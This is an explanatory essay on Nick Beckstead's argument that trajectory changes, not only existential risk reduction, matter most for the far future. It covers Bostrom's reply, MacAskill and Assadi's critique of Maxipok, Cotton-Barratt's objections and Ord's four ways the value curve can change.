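# Nick Beckstead on trajectory changes, and whether lasting influence needs lock-in

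## What did Beckstead argue, and what is a trajectory change?

Nick Beckstead is a philosopher. According to his *About Me* (2025), he was a research fellow at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, then worked in grant-making at Open Philanthropy, and later founded the Secure AI Project. *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013) is his doctoral dissertation from Rutgers University. Greaves and Tarsney's *Minimal and Expansive Longtermism* (2023) cites the dissertation first when it states the view now called longtermism, which is roughly that impact on the far future is the most important feature of what people do today.

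Beckstead's main thesis is that, from a global perspective, what matters most in expectation is to have the best expected effect on "the general trajectory along which our descendants develop" over millions, billions or even trillions of years. By "matters", he means good and bad consequences for the world, and he leaves open whose duty it is to bring about good ones and how much the present generation should sacrifice. "Our descendants" covers any valuable successors, human or not. "From a global perspective" refers to priorities for the world in general, which may differ from any one person's priorities. "In expectation" means that each possible outcome counts in proportion to its probability. He doesn't think it would help if everyone thought about the far future all the time, just as a financial trader may earn more by following simple rules than by calculating the expected return on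 every trade.

He calls his reasoning the "rough future-shaping argument". It has five steps:

1. Humanity may survive for millions, billions or trillions of years.
2. If it may, then the expected value of the future is astronomically great.
3. Some things humanity could do would be expected to shape the trajectory of its descendants in "not-ridiculously-small" ways.
4. If the future has that much expected value and such actions exist, then what matters most, from a global perspective, is doing what is best for the trajectory.
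5. Therefore, that is what matters most.

The conclusion follows from the earlier steps, so anyone who rejects it has to reject one of them. Step 1 is a weak claim, since it is only about what "may" be true. Step 3 depends on what counts as "not-ridiculously-small", and Beckstead says that making the future one millionth better, in expectation, is enough. (A one-in-a-thousand chance of making the future a thousandth better would qualify.) This is a millionth of the whole future, so if the future is as long as he thinks it may be, a benefit that fades within a few centuries falls far short.

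Beckstead calls the supporting arguments "highly speculative" and has no great confidence in the thesis himself. But he believes that it could well be true and that most thoughtful people give it less credence than they should. He thinks the reasons they neglect it are partly psychological. In *Nick Beckstead on the Importance of the Far Future*, a 2013 interview with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, he cites an experiment on two clean-water programmes for Rwandan refugees. Each programme would save 4,500 lives, one in a camp of 250,000 people and the other in a camp of 11,000. Participants significantly preferred the programme in the smaller camp, where the same number of lives made up a larger share. If intuition is unreliable with numbers like these, it is a poor guide to trillions of years. That is a fair reason to distrust the feeling that the thesis is absurd, but it is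 not evidence that anyone's influence will last. In the same interview, Beckstead concedes that he could have given a more thorough defence of the claim that humans could have an extremely large impact on the distant future. He didn't, partly because he feared philosophers would complain that it "isn't philosophy".

### The value assumptions

Steps 2 and 4 also need some ethics. Beckstead's method is to cut history into long periods (of 100, 1,000 or 10,000 years, say), give each a score for how well it goes, and add the scores up. He offers this as an approximation, with four assumptions behind it:

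- *Period Independence*: by and large, how much a period adds to the value of history does not depend on what happens in other periods.
- *Additionality*: a period with standard good things in it, such as people leading good lives, goes better than an empty one.
- *Temporal Impartiality*: the value of a period does not depend on when it comes.
- *Risk Neutrality*: an uncertain prospect is worth its expected value.

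If all four hold, the value of a long future that goes about equally well throughout is roughly proportional to its length, and the value of a slight improvement to every period adds up across all the periods.

All four have opponents. Some philosophers reject Additionality because they hold a strict person-affecting view, on which creating a person with a good life is not in itself good, since nobody would have missed out had that person never existed. Beckstead answers that on their view human extinction would hardly matter, except through its effects on people already alive. Others think that once there has been enough good in the world, more of it counts for less, which conflicts with Period Independence. Beckstead responds with an example in which world leaders decide to pay for an asteroid deflection system, mainly for the sake of future generations. Scientists then discover that a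 large and happy civilisation, now out of reach, planted life on Earth long ago. The leaders conclude that the system matters less than they had thought, because the universe has already contained so much good. Beckstead finds that conclusion unreasonable, and he seems right. He also disagrees with economists who discount future benefits only because they come later, and uses the example of broken glass buried in a forest, where it could injure a child. At a discount rate of 5% a year, an injury ten years from now counts as more than a hundred times worse than an identical injury a century after that.

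Beckstead has the most trouble with Risk Neutrality. He shows that the simplest assumptions supporting his thesis also imply what he calls fanaticism, the view that any non-zero chance of an infinitely good outcome is better than any chance of a finitely good one. He has no solution, and advises continuing to use the inconsistent principles "tastefully" until someone finds a better set.

### Existential risk and the development trajectory

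The most familiar way to affect the far future is to prevent a catastrophe that would end it. Beckstead follows the philosopher Nick Bostrom in defining an existential risk as a risk of human extinction, or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's potential for a good future. Such a loss need not involve any deaths. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, MacAskill and Assadi (2026) give the example of a stable global totalitarian regime from which the world never escapes. For people acting out of impartial concern for humanity, Bostrom proposes a rule of thumb called Maxipok, which is to maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome without an existential catastrophe.

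Beckstead has a good deal of sympathy for this. He calls existential risk reduction "potentially the most attractive way" of trying to shape the far future, because the threats are real, others have weak incentives to deal with them, and the work is worthwhile even for someone who knows very little about the far future. But he thinks Maxipok covers only one part of a larger class of ways to shape the far future, and he needs a more general idea to describe that class.

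That idea is the world's development trajectory, a rough summary of how the world will unfold over time: how rich people are, what technologies they have, how happy they are, how far science and culture have developed, and how well things are going overall. He suggests picturing a collection of graphs. Time runs along the bottom of each, and one of these quantities runs up the side. (Strictly, since the future may not be determined, he should speak of a probability distribution over many such collections, and he spares the reader the phrase.)

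Beckstead distinguishes three kinds of benefit. Proximate benefits are the short-run, fairly predictable good that an action does, such as the better life a child has after being cured of blindness. Speeding up development means moving the world along the same trajectory faster, which shifts the curve on his graphs to the left. The standard example is Edison's light bulb. If Edison had not invented it, someone else would have done so later, so the world gained some extra years of electric light. Beckstead suspects that much the same is true of computers, candles, wheelbarrows and the printing press. A trajectory change is a persistent alteration, slight or large, of the trajectory itself, which gives the curve a different course.

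Beckstead's extreme example of a trajectory change is preventing an existential catastrophe. He says that destroying a species of dolphin that people really loved would also be a trajectory change, though a much smaller one. So a trajectory change has no minimum size, but the difference it makes must persist.

### Why a small change might persist

Many human actions eventually leave no trace. To explain why some might have lasting effects, Beckstead borrows the idea of path dependence from the social sciences. A feature of the world is path-dependent when it could easily have been otherwise, came about through past events, and is now hard to change. The QWERTY keyboard is the standard example. Its layout happened to suit typewriter makers, many people learned it, and most people benefit from using the same layout. The United States Constitution is a more important example. Its framers could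 easily have produced a different document, and it is now difficult to amend. Beckstead counts Paul's writing of his epistles as a trajectory change on similar grounds, because Christian morality still influences the world and need not have taken exactly the form it did.

Beckstead adds that he is interested in effects lasting much longer than the standard examples of path dependence. This qualification is important because the evidence we have is for the standard examples. A keyboard layout can illustrate how a convention becomes entrenched, but it isn't evidence that anything stays entrenched for a million years.

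Beckstead also raises an obvious objection himself, which is that people in the future can presumably solve the problems they face, and they will have better tools. He sees two ways this can fail. A standard may become so entrenched that fixing it isn't worth the effort. Or values may shift, so that later people see nothing wrong with something their ancestors would have called a problem, and don't want to use their better tools to fix it.

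Beckstead's main example of a trajectory change short of catastrophe is teaching the next generation slightly better moral values. Better values might lower existential risk, but he argues that they could matter apart from that, by making a small and persistent difference to social norms, political systems or other traditions. The rest of the future would then be better by some fraction, even if no disaster were averted. Changes like this, which neither cause nor prevent an existential catastrophe, are smaller trajectory changes. Beckstead thinks they may deserve as much thought as existential risk, depending on how hard they are to bring about compared with reducing that risk. He says they could happen but doesn't estimate how often a moral lesson lasts for many generations.

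### One school system

These terms are easy to confuse because a single action can fall under nearly all of them. Suppose a country improves its schools by training teachers better, and its children learn to read earlier and reason more carefully.

The proximate benefits are that the children enjoy school more and later find better work. As adults they are more productive, and the country reaches in 2080 the level of wealth it would otherwise have reached in 2082. If the graphs with and without the reform follow the same course two years apart from then on, the reform has sped up development. Now suppose the schools also make people a little more concerned for strangers. They write this concern into their laws and pass it on to their children, and a million years later people still treat one another slightly better than they otherwise would have. In that case the two sets of graphs never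 converge, and the reform has produced a smaller trajectory change.

Better education might also reduce existential risk. Greaves and Tarsney point out that it would produce more informed voters, who might demand better policies on climate change, nuclear non-proliferation and pandemic preparedness, and that it might improve the pool of scientists, engineers and officials who manage these dangers. They think it is fairly clear that education would reduce the risk, but much less clear by how much. If one of those officials prevented an existential catastrophe, that would be an extreme trajectory change. Beckstead counts reducing existential risk as a kind of trajectory change, so it makes no sense to ask which of the two is better, but we can ask whether to work on existential risk or on smaller trajectory changes.

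Ripple effects instead concern how a result comes about. They are the indirect effects of an action, which pass from person to person and into later generations. When someone cures a child's blindness, the parents gain free time, the school spends less on special teaching, and the child grows up to be more productive. These changes affect other people, who affect others in turn. The school reform would speed up development through ripple effects, and if it also changed the trajectory, it would do so through them too. Some other trajectory changes hardly depend on ripple effects. Deflecting an asteroid, for example, immediately gives humanity a different future.

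"Broad" and "targeted" describe strategies rather than results. A minister who improves schools because good things tend to follow from an educated public, without knowing which, is following a broad strategy. One who designs a course to make future officials take pandemics seriously is following a more targeted one. Beckstead puts efforts to stop an asteroid from hitting the Earth at the targeted end of the range, and "Teach our children to be good stewards of the future" somewhere in the middle. A broad strategy may turn out to be a good way of reducing existential risk, and someone might use a targeted one to pursue a smaller trajectory change, such as one clause of a constitution.

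One kind of benefit can also lead to another. For example, faster technological progress in the past let astronomers track the large asteroids near Earth sooner, which lowered the risk of extinction. The speed-up therefore made a trajectory change more likely. Because of such effects, Beckstead's comparisons apply to each kind of benefit "in itself", ignoring its knock-on effects.

### Later usage, and lock-in

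Some writers keep Beckstead's usage and others narrow it. *Trajectory change*, a reference entry on the EA Forum, the effective altruism movement's discussion site, follows him in counting existential risk reduction as a trajectory change and speeding up development as something else. William MacAskill, in the discussion of *Existential risk, and an alternative framework*, explains that his book *What We Owe the Future* keeps "trajectory change" for improvements in how good the future is if civilisation survives, and treats ensuring survival separately, because some moral views rank the two very differently. Someone who thinks that a large drop in future population would be no great loss has more reason to care about the quality of the future than about ensuring survival. MacAskill and Assadi draw the same line when they divide an action's value into "existential impact", which comes from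 changing the probability of catastrophe, and "trajectory impact", which comes from changing the value of a future without one. On their usage, the school's effect on pandemic policy falls outside trajectory impact to the extent that it only makes catastrophe less likely, whereas Beckstead's usage makes preventing the catastrophe the largest trajectory change there is.

Lock-in here means that a feature of the world becomes very unlikely to change for an extremely long time. Beckstead frames his argument in terms of path dependence and persistence, which are not quite the same as lock-in. The QWERTY layout is path-dependent, yet it could be gone in fifty years. The concern for strangers in the school example might persist only because each generation happened to teach it to the next, and it could have been lost each time. In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), MacAskill sets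 three conditions for an effect that could matter as extinction does: history could easily have gone without it, it should last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and it should predictably change the expected value of the future. Paul's epistles easily meet the first condition. They are about two thousand years old, so if civilisation lasts a billion years, they have so far lasted for only two millionths of its lifetime, far short of the second condition.

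## Why trajectory changes and not only existential risk?

Beckstead's case for trajectory changes begins as a case for reducing existential risk. In his dissertation, he estimates civilisation's expected lifespan and calculates how much a tiny reduction in existential risk would add. He then points out that other lasting changes could add as much.

### The arithmetic

He gives humanity at least a 1% chance of surviving for a billion years and, if it gets that far, at least a 1% chance of surviving for 100 trillion. Counting only the longest future, the expected duration is at least

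1% × 1% × 100 trillion years = 10 billion years.

That is 100 million centuries. If future centuries go at least as well as the present one, the future is worth at least 100 million times as much as everything that happened in the last hundred years. (He is inclined to think that the centuries of a vast, long-lived civilisation would go much better than ours, so he regards this as a cautious figure.)

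Suppose humanity lowers the probability of an existential catastrophe by one in a million. A millionth of 10 billion years is 10,000 years, or 100 centuries. Beckstead compares this with a worldwide triumph that makes this century go twice as well as it otherwise would. That triumph gains one extra century's worth of value, a hundredth of what the cut in risk achieves. Speeding up development does no better, since he thinks we could bring progress forward by decades at most. Both comparisons leave out ripple effects. A cut of one in a million also seems achievable. Scientists have put the chance of a ten-kilometre asteroid hitting the Earth in a given century at about that level, and astronomers have already tracked most of the large asteroids nearby.

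Almost all of this depends on the 100-trillion-year future. Without it, a 1% chance of a billion years comes to 10 million expected years, and a one-in-a-million cut in risk adds ten expected years, a tenth of the gain from doubling the value of this century. Anyone who gives the longest future less than about a one-in-a-million chance would therefore rank doubling the value of this century above the cut in risk.

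The same calculation applies to a small improvement. If the whole future goes one millionth better, the gain is a millionth of 100 million centuries' worth of value, which is again 100 centuries' worth. But the improvement has to last as long as the future does. If it faded after the first billion years, it would be worth about 1,000 years instead of 10,000. Extinction is permanent without anyone maintaining it, whereas people would have to maintain a slightly better social norm for it to last.

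### From existential risk to trajectory changes

Beckstead concludes that we should focus on trajectory changes, which include preventing existential catastrophes. He grants that preventing a catastrophe would do more good than a smaller trajectory change. But people choose between efforts with uncertain results, and a smaller change may be much easier to bring about. Suppose the same money could either lower existential risk by one in ten million or spread a norm that makes the future one millionth better. Spreading the norm would then do about ten times as much expected good.

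In a May 2013 post, Beckstead wrote that "X is a bigger problem than Y" is only a weak argument for working on X. We also need to know how much effort each problem already receives, how tractable it is, how much good further resources would do, and whether some part of it offers an especially good opportunity. He didn't have that information for smaller trajectory changes. When a reader asked for numbers, he defended making broad claims without them, and he later acknowledged that he had no quantitative arguments and saw no clear way to develop any. His argument leaves open whether existential risk or something else should come first.

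The post presents this as a correction to Bostrom's "astronomical waste" argument, named after a 2003 paper in which Bostrom told utilitarians to put minimising existential risk first. Beckstead sets the argument out in six steps. The first three say that humanity's expected future influence is astronomically great, that the expected value of the future is therefore astronomically great too, and that what matters most is therefore to maximise humanity's long-term potential. Beckstead keeps these and rewrites the rest:

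| Step | Original argument | Beckstead's version |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Some actions should reduce existential risk by an amount that isn't ridiculously small. | Some actions should change the development trajectory by an amount that isn't ridiculously small. |
| 5 | If so, and if long-term potential matters most, the best action depends mainly on effects on existential risk. | If so, and if long-term potential matters most, the best action depends mainly on effects on the trajectory. |
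| 6 | So the best action depends mainly on effects on existential risk. | So the best action depends mainly on effects on the trajectory. |

Beckstead doubts step 5 of the original argument because the earlier steps don't rule out other ways of raising humanity's long-term potential. He calls the new version strictly more plausible, though less focused. That seems right, because reducing existential risk also improves the expected trajectory, so the new conclusion holds whenever the old one does.

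The new version can also appeal to people who see no value in creating extra lives. Beckstead makes this point in the Global Priorities Project's *A relatively atheoretical perspective on astronomical waste*, using an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A community uses up its resources, which makes life slightly better for two centuries and much worse for many centuries afterwards. The choice also changes who is born, so it is hard to say that it harmed any of the later people, none of whom would have existed if the community had conserved its resources. Most people still think the community had a moral reason to conserve. Beckstead adds a "Principle of Scale", on which giving a better life to N future people is N times as good as giving one to a single future person. If the expected number of future people is enormous, a lasting change in how well they live therefore matters enormously,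 even to someone who doesn't care how many of them there are. Such a person might give no weight to preventing extinction, and so have no reason to accept Maxipok, but could still care a great deal about trajectory changes.

### Bostrom's reply

Beckstead e-mailed his argument to Bostrom before publishing it, and printed the reply at the end of the post. Bostrom begins by saying that one can always make a principle more likely to be correct by weakening it, until one arrives at "do what is best" and the analytic philosopher can rest, "having achieved perfect sterility". This is a fair complaint about usefulness, because Maxipok directs people to a list of threats, while "improve the trajectory" gives them much less idea where to look. But a principle can be useful without following from the argument for it, so the complaint doesn't fix step 5.

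Bostrom next points out that existential risk already covers many trajectory changes, because becoming permanently stuck in a "radically suboptimal state" is an existential catastrophe. This includes a permanent world tyranny, but not a future that is permanently a hundredth worse than it could have been, because the definition requires a drastic loss of potential. In the discussion below the post, Beckstead tentatively suggests some flaws that might persist without being drastic. A constitution might favour one class of people and be changeable only by a supermajority that never forms. An early civilisation might divide up resources according to wealth, leaving a smaller share to the people who would have used them well.

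In the most important part of his reply, Bostrom says that the idea of existential risk is more useful the more sharply the likely futures divide into very good ones and very bad ones. If many equally plausible futures vary by degrees, the idea is less useful and we have to fall back on a more complicated calculation. He gives two reasons for expecting a sharp division. Extinction is close to all-or-nothing, and there is "a thought" that many sufficiently good civilisations would "asymptote to the optimal track", meaning they would come ever closer to the best path whatever their starting point. If so, a slightly worse start would hardly matter over a billion years.

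He acknowledges that this leaves some questions open. He grants that reducing the chance of outcomes worse than nothing is obviously important, and that global values and coordination might vary by degrees and affect the long-run outcome by degrees. He suggests that one promising aim is a civilisation we could trust to resolve moral questions well where they have answers and to find acceptable compromises where they don't. He adds that Maxipok is neutral between direct methods, such as asteroid defence, and indirect ones.

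Beckstead agrees that a key question is how many stable outcomes are open to advanced civilisations. If those that survive long enough converge on something close to the best outcome, existential risk is the more interesting idea, but if they could settle into many different states, trajectory changes in general are. He insists that unless we are highly confident of convergence, the astronomical waste argument alone can't show that reducing existential risk matters more. He is right, because doubts about convergence affect the expected value of trajectory changes. Someone who is 90% confident that civilisation will correct any small flaw should discount the value of preventing one by a factor of ten. Preventing the flaw is still the better choice if it is more than ten times easier than a cut in existential risk that was equally valuable before the discount.

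### Two kinds of impact

The exchange ended there in 2013, with neither of them having shown how likely convergence is. In *Beyond Existential Risk*, William MacAskill and Guive Assadi return to it and try to state exactly what Maxipok requires. They compare each action *x* with a baseline *b*, in which the agent simply wastes the time or money. *P* is the probability of avoiding an existential catastrophe, and *K* is the expected value of the future if no catastrophe happens. Taking the value of a catastrophe as zero, the gain from the action is

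$$(P_x - P_b)K_b + P_x(K_x - K_b).$$

The part before the plus sign is the action's existential impact, and the part after it is the trajectory impact. The formula also shows that reducing risk by one in a million is not quite equivalent to making the future one millionth better. If the chance of avoiding catastrophe is 80%, raising it by one in a million is worth a millionth of *K*, but making the surviving futures a millionth better is worth only 80% of that, because there is a 20% chance that no such future will exist.

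MacAskill and Assadi also give an example in which the two kinds of impact conflict. Advanced bioweapons have given small terrorist groups the means to kill everyone on Earth, and governments must decide whether to form a strong world government. Doing so would cut the risk of extinction from bioterrorism this century from 1% to 0%, but it would also reduce cultural and moral diversity and lock in more authoritarian control, making the future 5% less valuable at all times. If a future without the world government has a value of 1, and we ignore other risks, the expected value is 0.99 × 1 = 0.99 without it and 1 × 0.95 = 0.95 with it. The world government's existential impact is +0.01 and its trajectory impact is −0.05, a net loss of 0.04. Governments following Maxipok would form it anyway. Forethought's *Against Maxipok*, a summary by MacAskill and Assadi, describes this as "saving the world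 in a way that makes it worse".

The example stipulates that the 5% loss lasts for ever, which a believer in convergence would deny. If there is more than an 80% chance that the loss would disappear early enough to be negligible, the expected loss falls below 1% and the world government becomes the better choice. So the case is a counterexample to Maxipok only for people who are less than 80% confident that civilisation would recover that early.

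### Do futures fall into two clusters?

MacAskill and Assadi turn Bostrom's condition into a claim they call Dichotomy. Under Dichotomy, the possible values of the future form two tight clusters, one near zero and one very high, and nothing we do can move the future outside them. If so, the only large gain comes from moving probability from the low cluster to the high one. It would then follow that any action that does nearly as much good as possible also does nearly as much as possible to reduce existential risk, which is their precise version of Maxipok. They consider three defences of Dichotomy and reject all three.

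MacAskill and Assadi discuss Bostrom's idea of convergence, which holds that any civilisation close enough to the best path gets pulled in. They compare this to a planet's gravity. Their counterexample is an immortal dictator who controls everything, and who might learn what is good and not care, or might avoid moral arguments for fear of being persuaded. A defender could reply that in a very rich future, even selfish people would run out of things to buy for themselves and spend nearly everything on moral aims. But some selfish desires are hard to satisfy, such as the desire to live as long as possible or to collect star systems as others collect stamps. People who do spend on moral aims may also have the wrong ones, and fill the cosmos with temples to their favoured god. The dictator example shows that survival doesn't guarantee convergence, but it leaves open how likely convergence is,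 and MacAskill and Assadi don't give a probability.

Another defence is that value has an upper limit, low enough for most surviving civilisations to come close to it. This is intuitively plausible to some extent. A hundred billion free and happy people living on a restored Earth sounds like a large fraction of the best we could hope for, and few would accept a 99.9% risk of extinction for a chance of something better. But the limit has to fall within a narrow range. If it is too high, ordinary good futures won't come close to it, and if it is too low, we are near it already and have little reason to care about the long future. Such a limit also makes the value of what we do today depend on how well ancient or alien societies fared, a consequence Beckstead objected to in his asteroid example. And badness doesn't seem to have a similar limit, since a hellish future with ten times as many victims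 seems about ten times as bad. Bad futures would then vary enormously in how bad they are, and even a tiny chance of the worst ones could give human survival a negative expected value, which conflicts with maxipok.

The last defence is that the best use of resources might be far better than almost any other likely use, perhaps a thousand times better, which would make every future without it close to worthless by comparison. The evidence is thin and mixed. In one survey, more than half of respondents rated their most intense experience as at least twice as intense as the next. But sensations such as brightness and weight grow only with the logarithm of the physical stimulus, and some evidence suggests that pleasure does too. MacAskill and Assadi stay agnostic about the claim.

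They think Dichotomy fails even if this last claim is true, because different groups may end up controlling different parts of the future. If only one group uses its resources in the best way, the value of the whole depends on that group's share, which could be anywhere from 0% to 100%. Raising the share from 30% to 31% would improve the future without averting any catastrophe. A commenter on the paper objected that with a vast number of groups the differences would average out, making the total hard to influence. That would be true if the groups developed independently, but changing the values they all inherit, before they separate, would shift the average.

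Their other general argument is that we don't know whether civilisations converge or whether value has a limit, and averaging a two-cluster distribution with more spread-out ones leaves some probability in the middle. MacAskill and Assadi admit that the two-cluster view could still dominate the average, despite being unlikely, if the best futures were vastly better on that view. They reply that the comparisons needed to get this result also let ever more extreme and improbable views dominate, until the expected value of the best use of resources exceeds any finite number. In this case, it is defenders of Maxipok who face Beckstead's problem of fanaticism.

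### What a defender of Maxipok can still say

Maxipok is a rule of thumb, so a counterexample does not necessarily refute it. In *All of Owen Cotton-Barratt's Comments + Replies*, on the EA Forum, Cotton-Barratt says that calling Maxipok "false" is a "type error". The relevant test is how often it gives good answers compared with other rules the same people might have followed. He objects that the precise version in *Beyond Existential Risk* is much stronger than the one he would have accepted even when he broadly favoured Maxipok, and that a strong version needs an implausibly strong Dichotomy.

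Cotton-Barratt finds a weaker claim more attractive. Of the things we could lock in with predictable long-term effects, most of those that take us away from the best outcomes would leave less than 10% of the value we could otherwise have had, and so would already count as existential catastrophes. He mentions one exception, a universe split evenly between a civilisation that uses its half well and one that doesn't. The world government, with its loss of 5%, would be another. If such cases are rare, following Maxipok will usually be right. But the claim rests on an intuition about how large the losses from lock-in tend to be, and he gives no evidence for it. It also leaves out Beckstead's many small, unpredictable improvements, because it covers only predictable effects.

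Cotton-Barratt also objects that people have no reason to give up Maxipok until they have a better rule. MacAskill and Assadi propose that people work on "grand challenges", events around which our decisions could change the expected value of the future by at least 0.1%. He replies that they don't directly argue that trying to follow this advice would do more good than trying to follow Maxipok. In practice, it is easier to recognise a threat of extinction than to tell whether a treaty will make the next billion years 0.1% better. Maxipok may also be easier to agree on, because rival powers with very different values can all want to avoid ending the world, even if they could never agree on which values or institutions should last.

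## Do ordinary good works and broad improvements compound into lasting change?

Most people who do good cure diseases, teach children or make useful things, without trying to choose the values or institutions of the far future. Beckstead thinks such work may shape the far future anyway, because its benefits can compound. A child cured of blindness, for example, may later make other people more productive, and they may do the same for others. Many economies have grown steadily for about two hundred years, and Beckstead finds it plausible that if they had started larger, the extra resources would have grown at a similar rate. Economists assume something like this when they value money today above the same sum later because its owner could invest it in the meantime. If the benefits of curing the child grow in the same way, most of them go to later generations rather than to the child.

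Beckstead thinks some good works have larger ripple effects than others. He suspects that hospice care and anaesthetics for animals, which relieve suffering now, have much smaller ripple effects than better computers. For the same reason, he came to see reducing suffering on factory farms as much less important, relative to other things, than he had before.

### What growth does to a benefit

Suppose an economy produces 100 units a year and grows by 2% a year, and some good work makes it 1% larger, so that it starts from 101. After 200 years it is still 1% larger, producing about 5,300 units a year instead of about 5,250. The benefit seems to have multiplied fiftyfold, because the gap has grown from one unit to more than fifty. But the economy has stayed about six months ahead of where it would have been for the whole 200 years, since an economy growing at 2% a year takes about six months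 to grow by 1%.

Now suppose growth stops when output reaches 10,000 units. The larger economy gets there half a year sooner, and once the smaller one catches up, the two stay the same. People in the larger economy were richer in the meantime, so the benefit was real, but the same growth only happened earlier.

Greaves and Tarsney expect welfare on Earth to approach a ceiling. Happiness research suggests that beyond a certain point, more wealth does little for a person's welfare, and the planet can support only so many people at once. But they think faster growth could raise this ceiling if it led people to settle space sooner. The universe is expanding, so the number of galaxies humanity could ever reach falls every year, and people who left sooner could reach more of them.

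### Ord's four changes

The philosopher Toby Ord, in *Shaping humanity's longterm trajectory*, gives a way to measure such differences. Where Beckstead pictures a collection of graphs, Ord draws a single curve whose height, *v*(*t*), is the value of humanity per year at time *t*. The value of the future is the area under the curve:

$$V=\int_0^{\tau} v(t)\,dt=\bar{v}\,\tau.$$

Time 0 is the present, τ is the date humanity ends, and $\bar{v}$ is the average height of the curve between them. The present height is $v_0$ and the final height is $v_\tau$. As with Beckstead's scores for periods of history, this works only if we can assign value to particular times and add it up.

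Ord considers four simple ways in which the curve could change:

- An *advancement* moves the curve to the left by $\delta_t$ years, so that everything happens that much sooner.
- A *speed-up* squeezes the curve horizontally by a factor $\gamma_t$. With a factor of 1.01, humanity achieves in 100 years what would have taken 101, and in 1,000 years what would have taken 1,010.
- A *gain* raises the curve by the same amount, $\delta_v$, at every time.
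- An *enhancement* multiplies the height of the curve by the same factor, $\gamma_v$, at every time.

Beckstead's "speeding up development" is closest to Ord's "advancement", although it sounds like Ord's "speed-up". Beckstead's smaller trajectory changes are closer to Ord's gains and enhancements. The table gives the value each change adds, using approximations for small advancements and speed-ups.

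| Change | Added value if the end date stays fixed | Added value if the end date moves too | What the fixed-date value scales with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advancement | $(v_\tau-v_0)\,\delta_t$ | $-v_0\,\delta_t$ | How much better the final year is than the present one |
| Speed-up | $(v_\tau-\bar{v})(1-1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ | $-\bar{v}(1-1/\gamma_t)\,\tau$ | Duration, and how much better the final year is than the average one |
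| Gain | $\delta_v\,\tau$ | Does not apply | Duration |
| Enhancement | $(\gamma_v-1)\,\bar{v}\,\tau$ | Does not apply | Duration and average value |

Suppose the present year is worth 1 unit, the final year will be worth 10, the average year will be worth 9, and humanity will last for a million years. With a fixed end date, an advancement of one year adds 9 units, because humanity skips a year worth 1 and gets an extra year worth 10. An enhancement of one millionth also adds 9. A speed-up of one millionth and a gain of a millionth of a unit per year each add 1. If humanity lasts for a billion years instead, the speed-up and the gain each add 1,000 units and the enhancement adds 9,000, while the advancement still adds 9.

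Reducing existential risk raises the expected value of the future in the same way as an enhancement. If humanity's chance of surviving some near-term danger rises from 80% to 81%, the expected value rises by a factor of 81/80, as it would with an enhancement of 1.25%. Ord says that over a million-year future, advancing everything by one year is worth roughly as much as improving the chance of survival by one part in a million. He thinks improving the chance of survival is much easier, since advancing everything by a year might take as much effort as everyone now alive could put in over a year.

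### Whether the end date moves

Whether an advancement is good or bad depends on what eventually ends humanity. If the sun burns out or an asteroid strikes, the date is the same however fast people progress, so an advancement replaces a year at today's level with one at the final level. But if the end comes from something people do, such as inventing a weapon that soon kills everyone, faster progress may bring that forward too. In that case, humanity loses a year at today's level and gets nothing in return. In Forethought's *On the Value of Advancing Progress* (2024), Ord compares this to skipping an early song on an album that keeps getting better, where the listener reaches the best songs sooner but hears one good song fewer.

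Ord objects that people who praise progress rarely ask which kind of ending is more likely. He doesn't try to settle that question himself, and he isn't arguing that progress is bad. Historians can show that progress has made lives longer and richer so far, but that isn't evidence about whether it also shortens humanity's future. He mentions two ways in which faster progress could still be good if the end date moves. Humanity might skip a year of danger along with the year of progress, or some kinds of progress might advance more than others. For example, moral and institutional progress could make people safer, while faster technological progress puts them in more danger. The second possibility supports only particular kinds of progress, and it might even favour delaying others.

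### When an advancement never fades

There is one kind of curve on which compounding does everything its supporters hope for. If value grows exponentially, so that $v(t)=v_0e^{gt}$, then moving the curve left gives

$$v(t+\delta_t)=e^{g\delta_t}\,v(t),$$

which multiplies the value of every future moment by the same factor. An advancement then acts exactly like an enhancement. At 2% growth, a lead of half a year makes the whole future 1% better, however long it lasts.

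But the growth must continue all the way to the end date, and it must be growth in value, not just in income. Ord doubts this could happen over very long periods. Even 10,000 years of growth at 2% would multiply the starting level by about 10<sup>86</sup>, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. He suggests that if physical resources set the limit, value might instead grow with the cube of time, as civilisation spreads through space. In that case, a one-year lead would make a million-year future only about four millionths better, and a billion-year future about four billionths better.

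### Would it have happened anyway?

Ord applies the same test to speed-ups, gains and enhancements by asking whether the change would have happened later without the effort. Most scientific discoveries, like Edison's light bulb, would have come later anyway, so the improvement they bring isn't permanent, and its main long-run effect may be a small advancement. Farming, one of the largest events in economic history, greatly sped up human progress, but people invented it independently in at least five parts of the world, so whoever came first probably only brought it forward. The phonetic alphabet is a better candidate for a lasting speed-up, because it arose only once.

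Preventing extinction passes the test more easily, and so does saving something irreplaceable, such as a species or a work of art. Many enhancements have difficulty passing it, and Ord thinks the most likely to pass are those that come before some kind of lock-in. If a school reform would have come ten years later anyway, most of its economic effect is an advancement. It is an enhancement only if some of the difference it makes lasts beyond the point when the later reform would have caught up.

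### Moving faster through danger

Beckstead already accepted that speeding up development does relatively little in itself, but he replies that it may also change the probability of a catastrophe. He argues that a very long future is possible only if humanity can reach a state in which the risk of destruction in any given century is extremely small, perhaps through better political institutions or surveillance technology. The sooner humanity gets there, the less time it spends in danger. Faster progress may also make it less likely to run out of some resource that it needs only until it reaches a higher level of technology.

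He illustrates this with a deliberately rough estimate. Suppose the major nuclear powers have a 1% chance of going to war with one another over the coming century, that such a war has a 1% chance of turning into a large nuclear exchange, and that an exchange on that scale has a 1% chance of killing everyone. Suppose also that if humanity made the same progress in 99 years instead of 100, the probability of the powers going to war would fall by a hundredth. The reduction in existential risk is then

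1% × 1% × 1% × 1% = 10<sup>−8</sup>,

or one in 100 million. Multiplied by his 10 billion expected years of civilisation, that comes to 100 expected years, gained by moving one year faster.

As before, nearly all of the gain depends on the 100-trillion-year future, without which it falls to about five weeks. The estimate also assumes that danger builds up over time, so fewer years mean less danger. If the danger comes from inventions, faster progress brings the same inventions sooner and leaves less time to prepare. In an example from Greaves and Tarsney, the risk from advanced AI depends on the values of whoever is most powerful when it arrives. If those values are improving over time, faster growth could increase the risk. Greaves and Tarsney discuss Leopold Aschenbrenner's argument that growth shortens humanity's most dangerous period, but still find it unclear whether faster growth would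 raise or lower existential risk overall.

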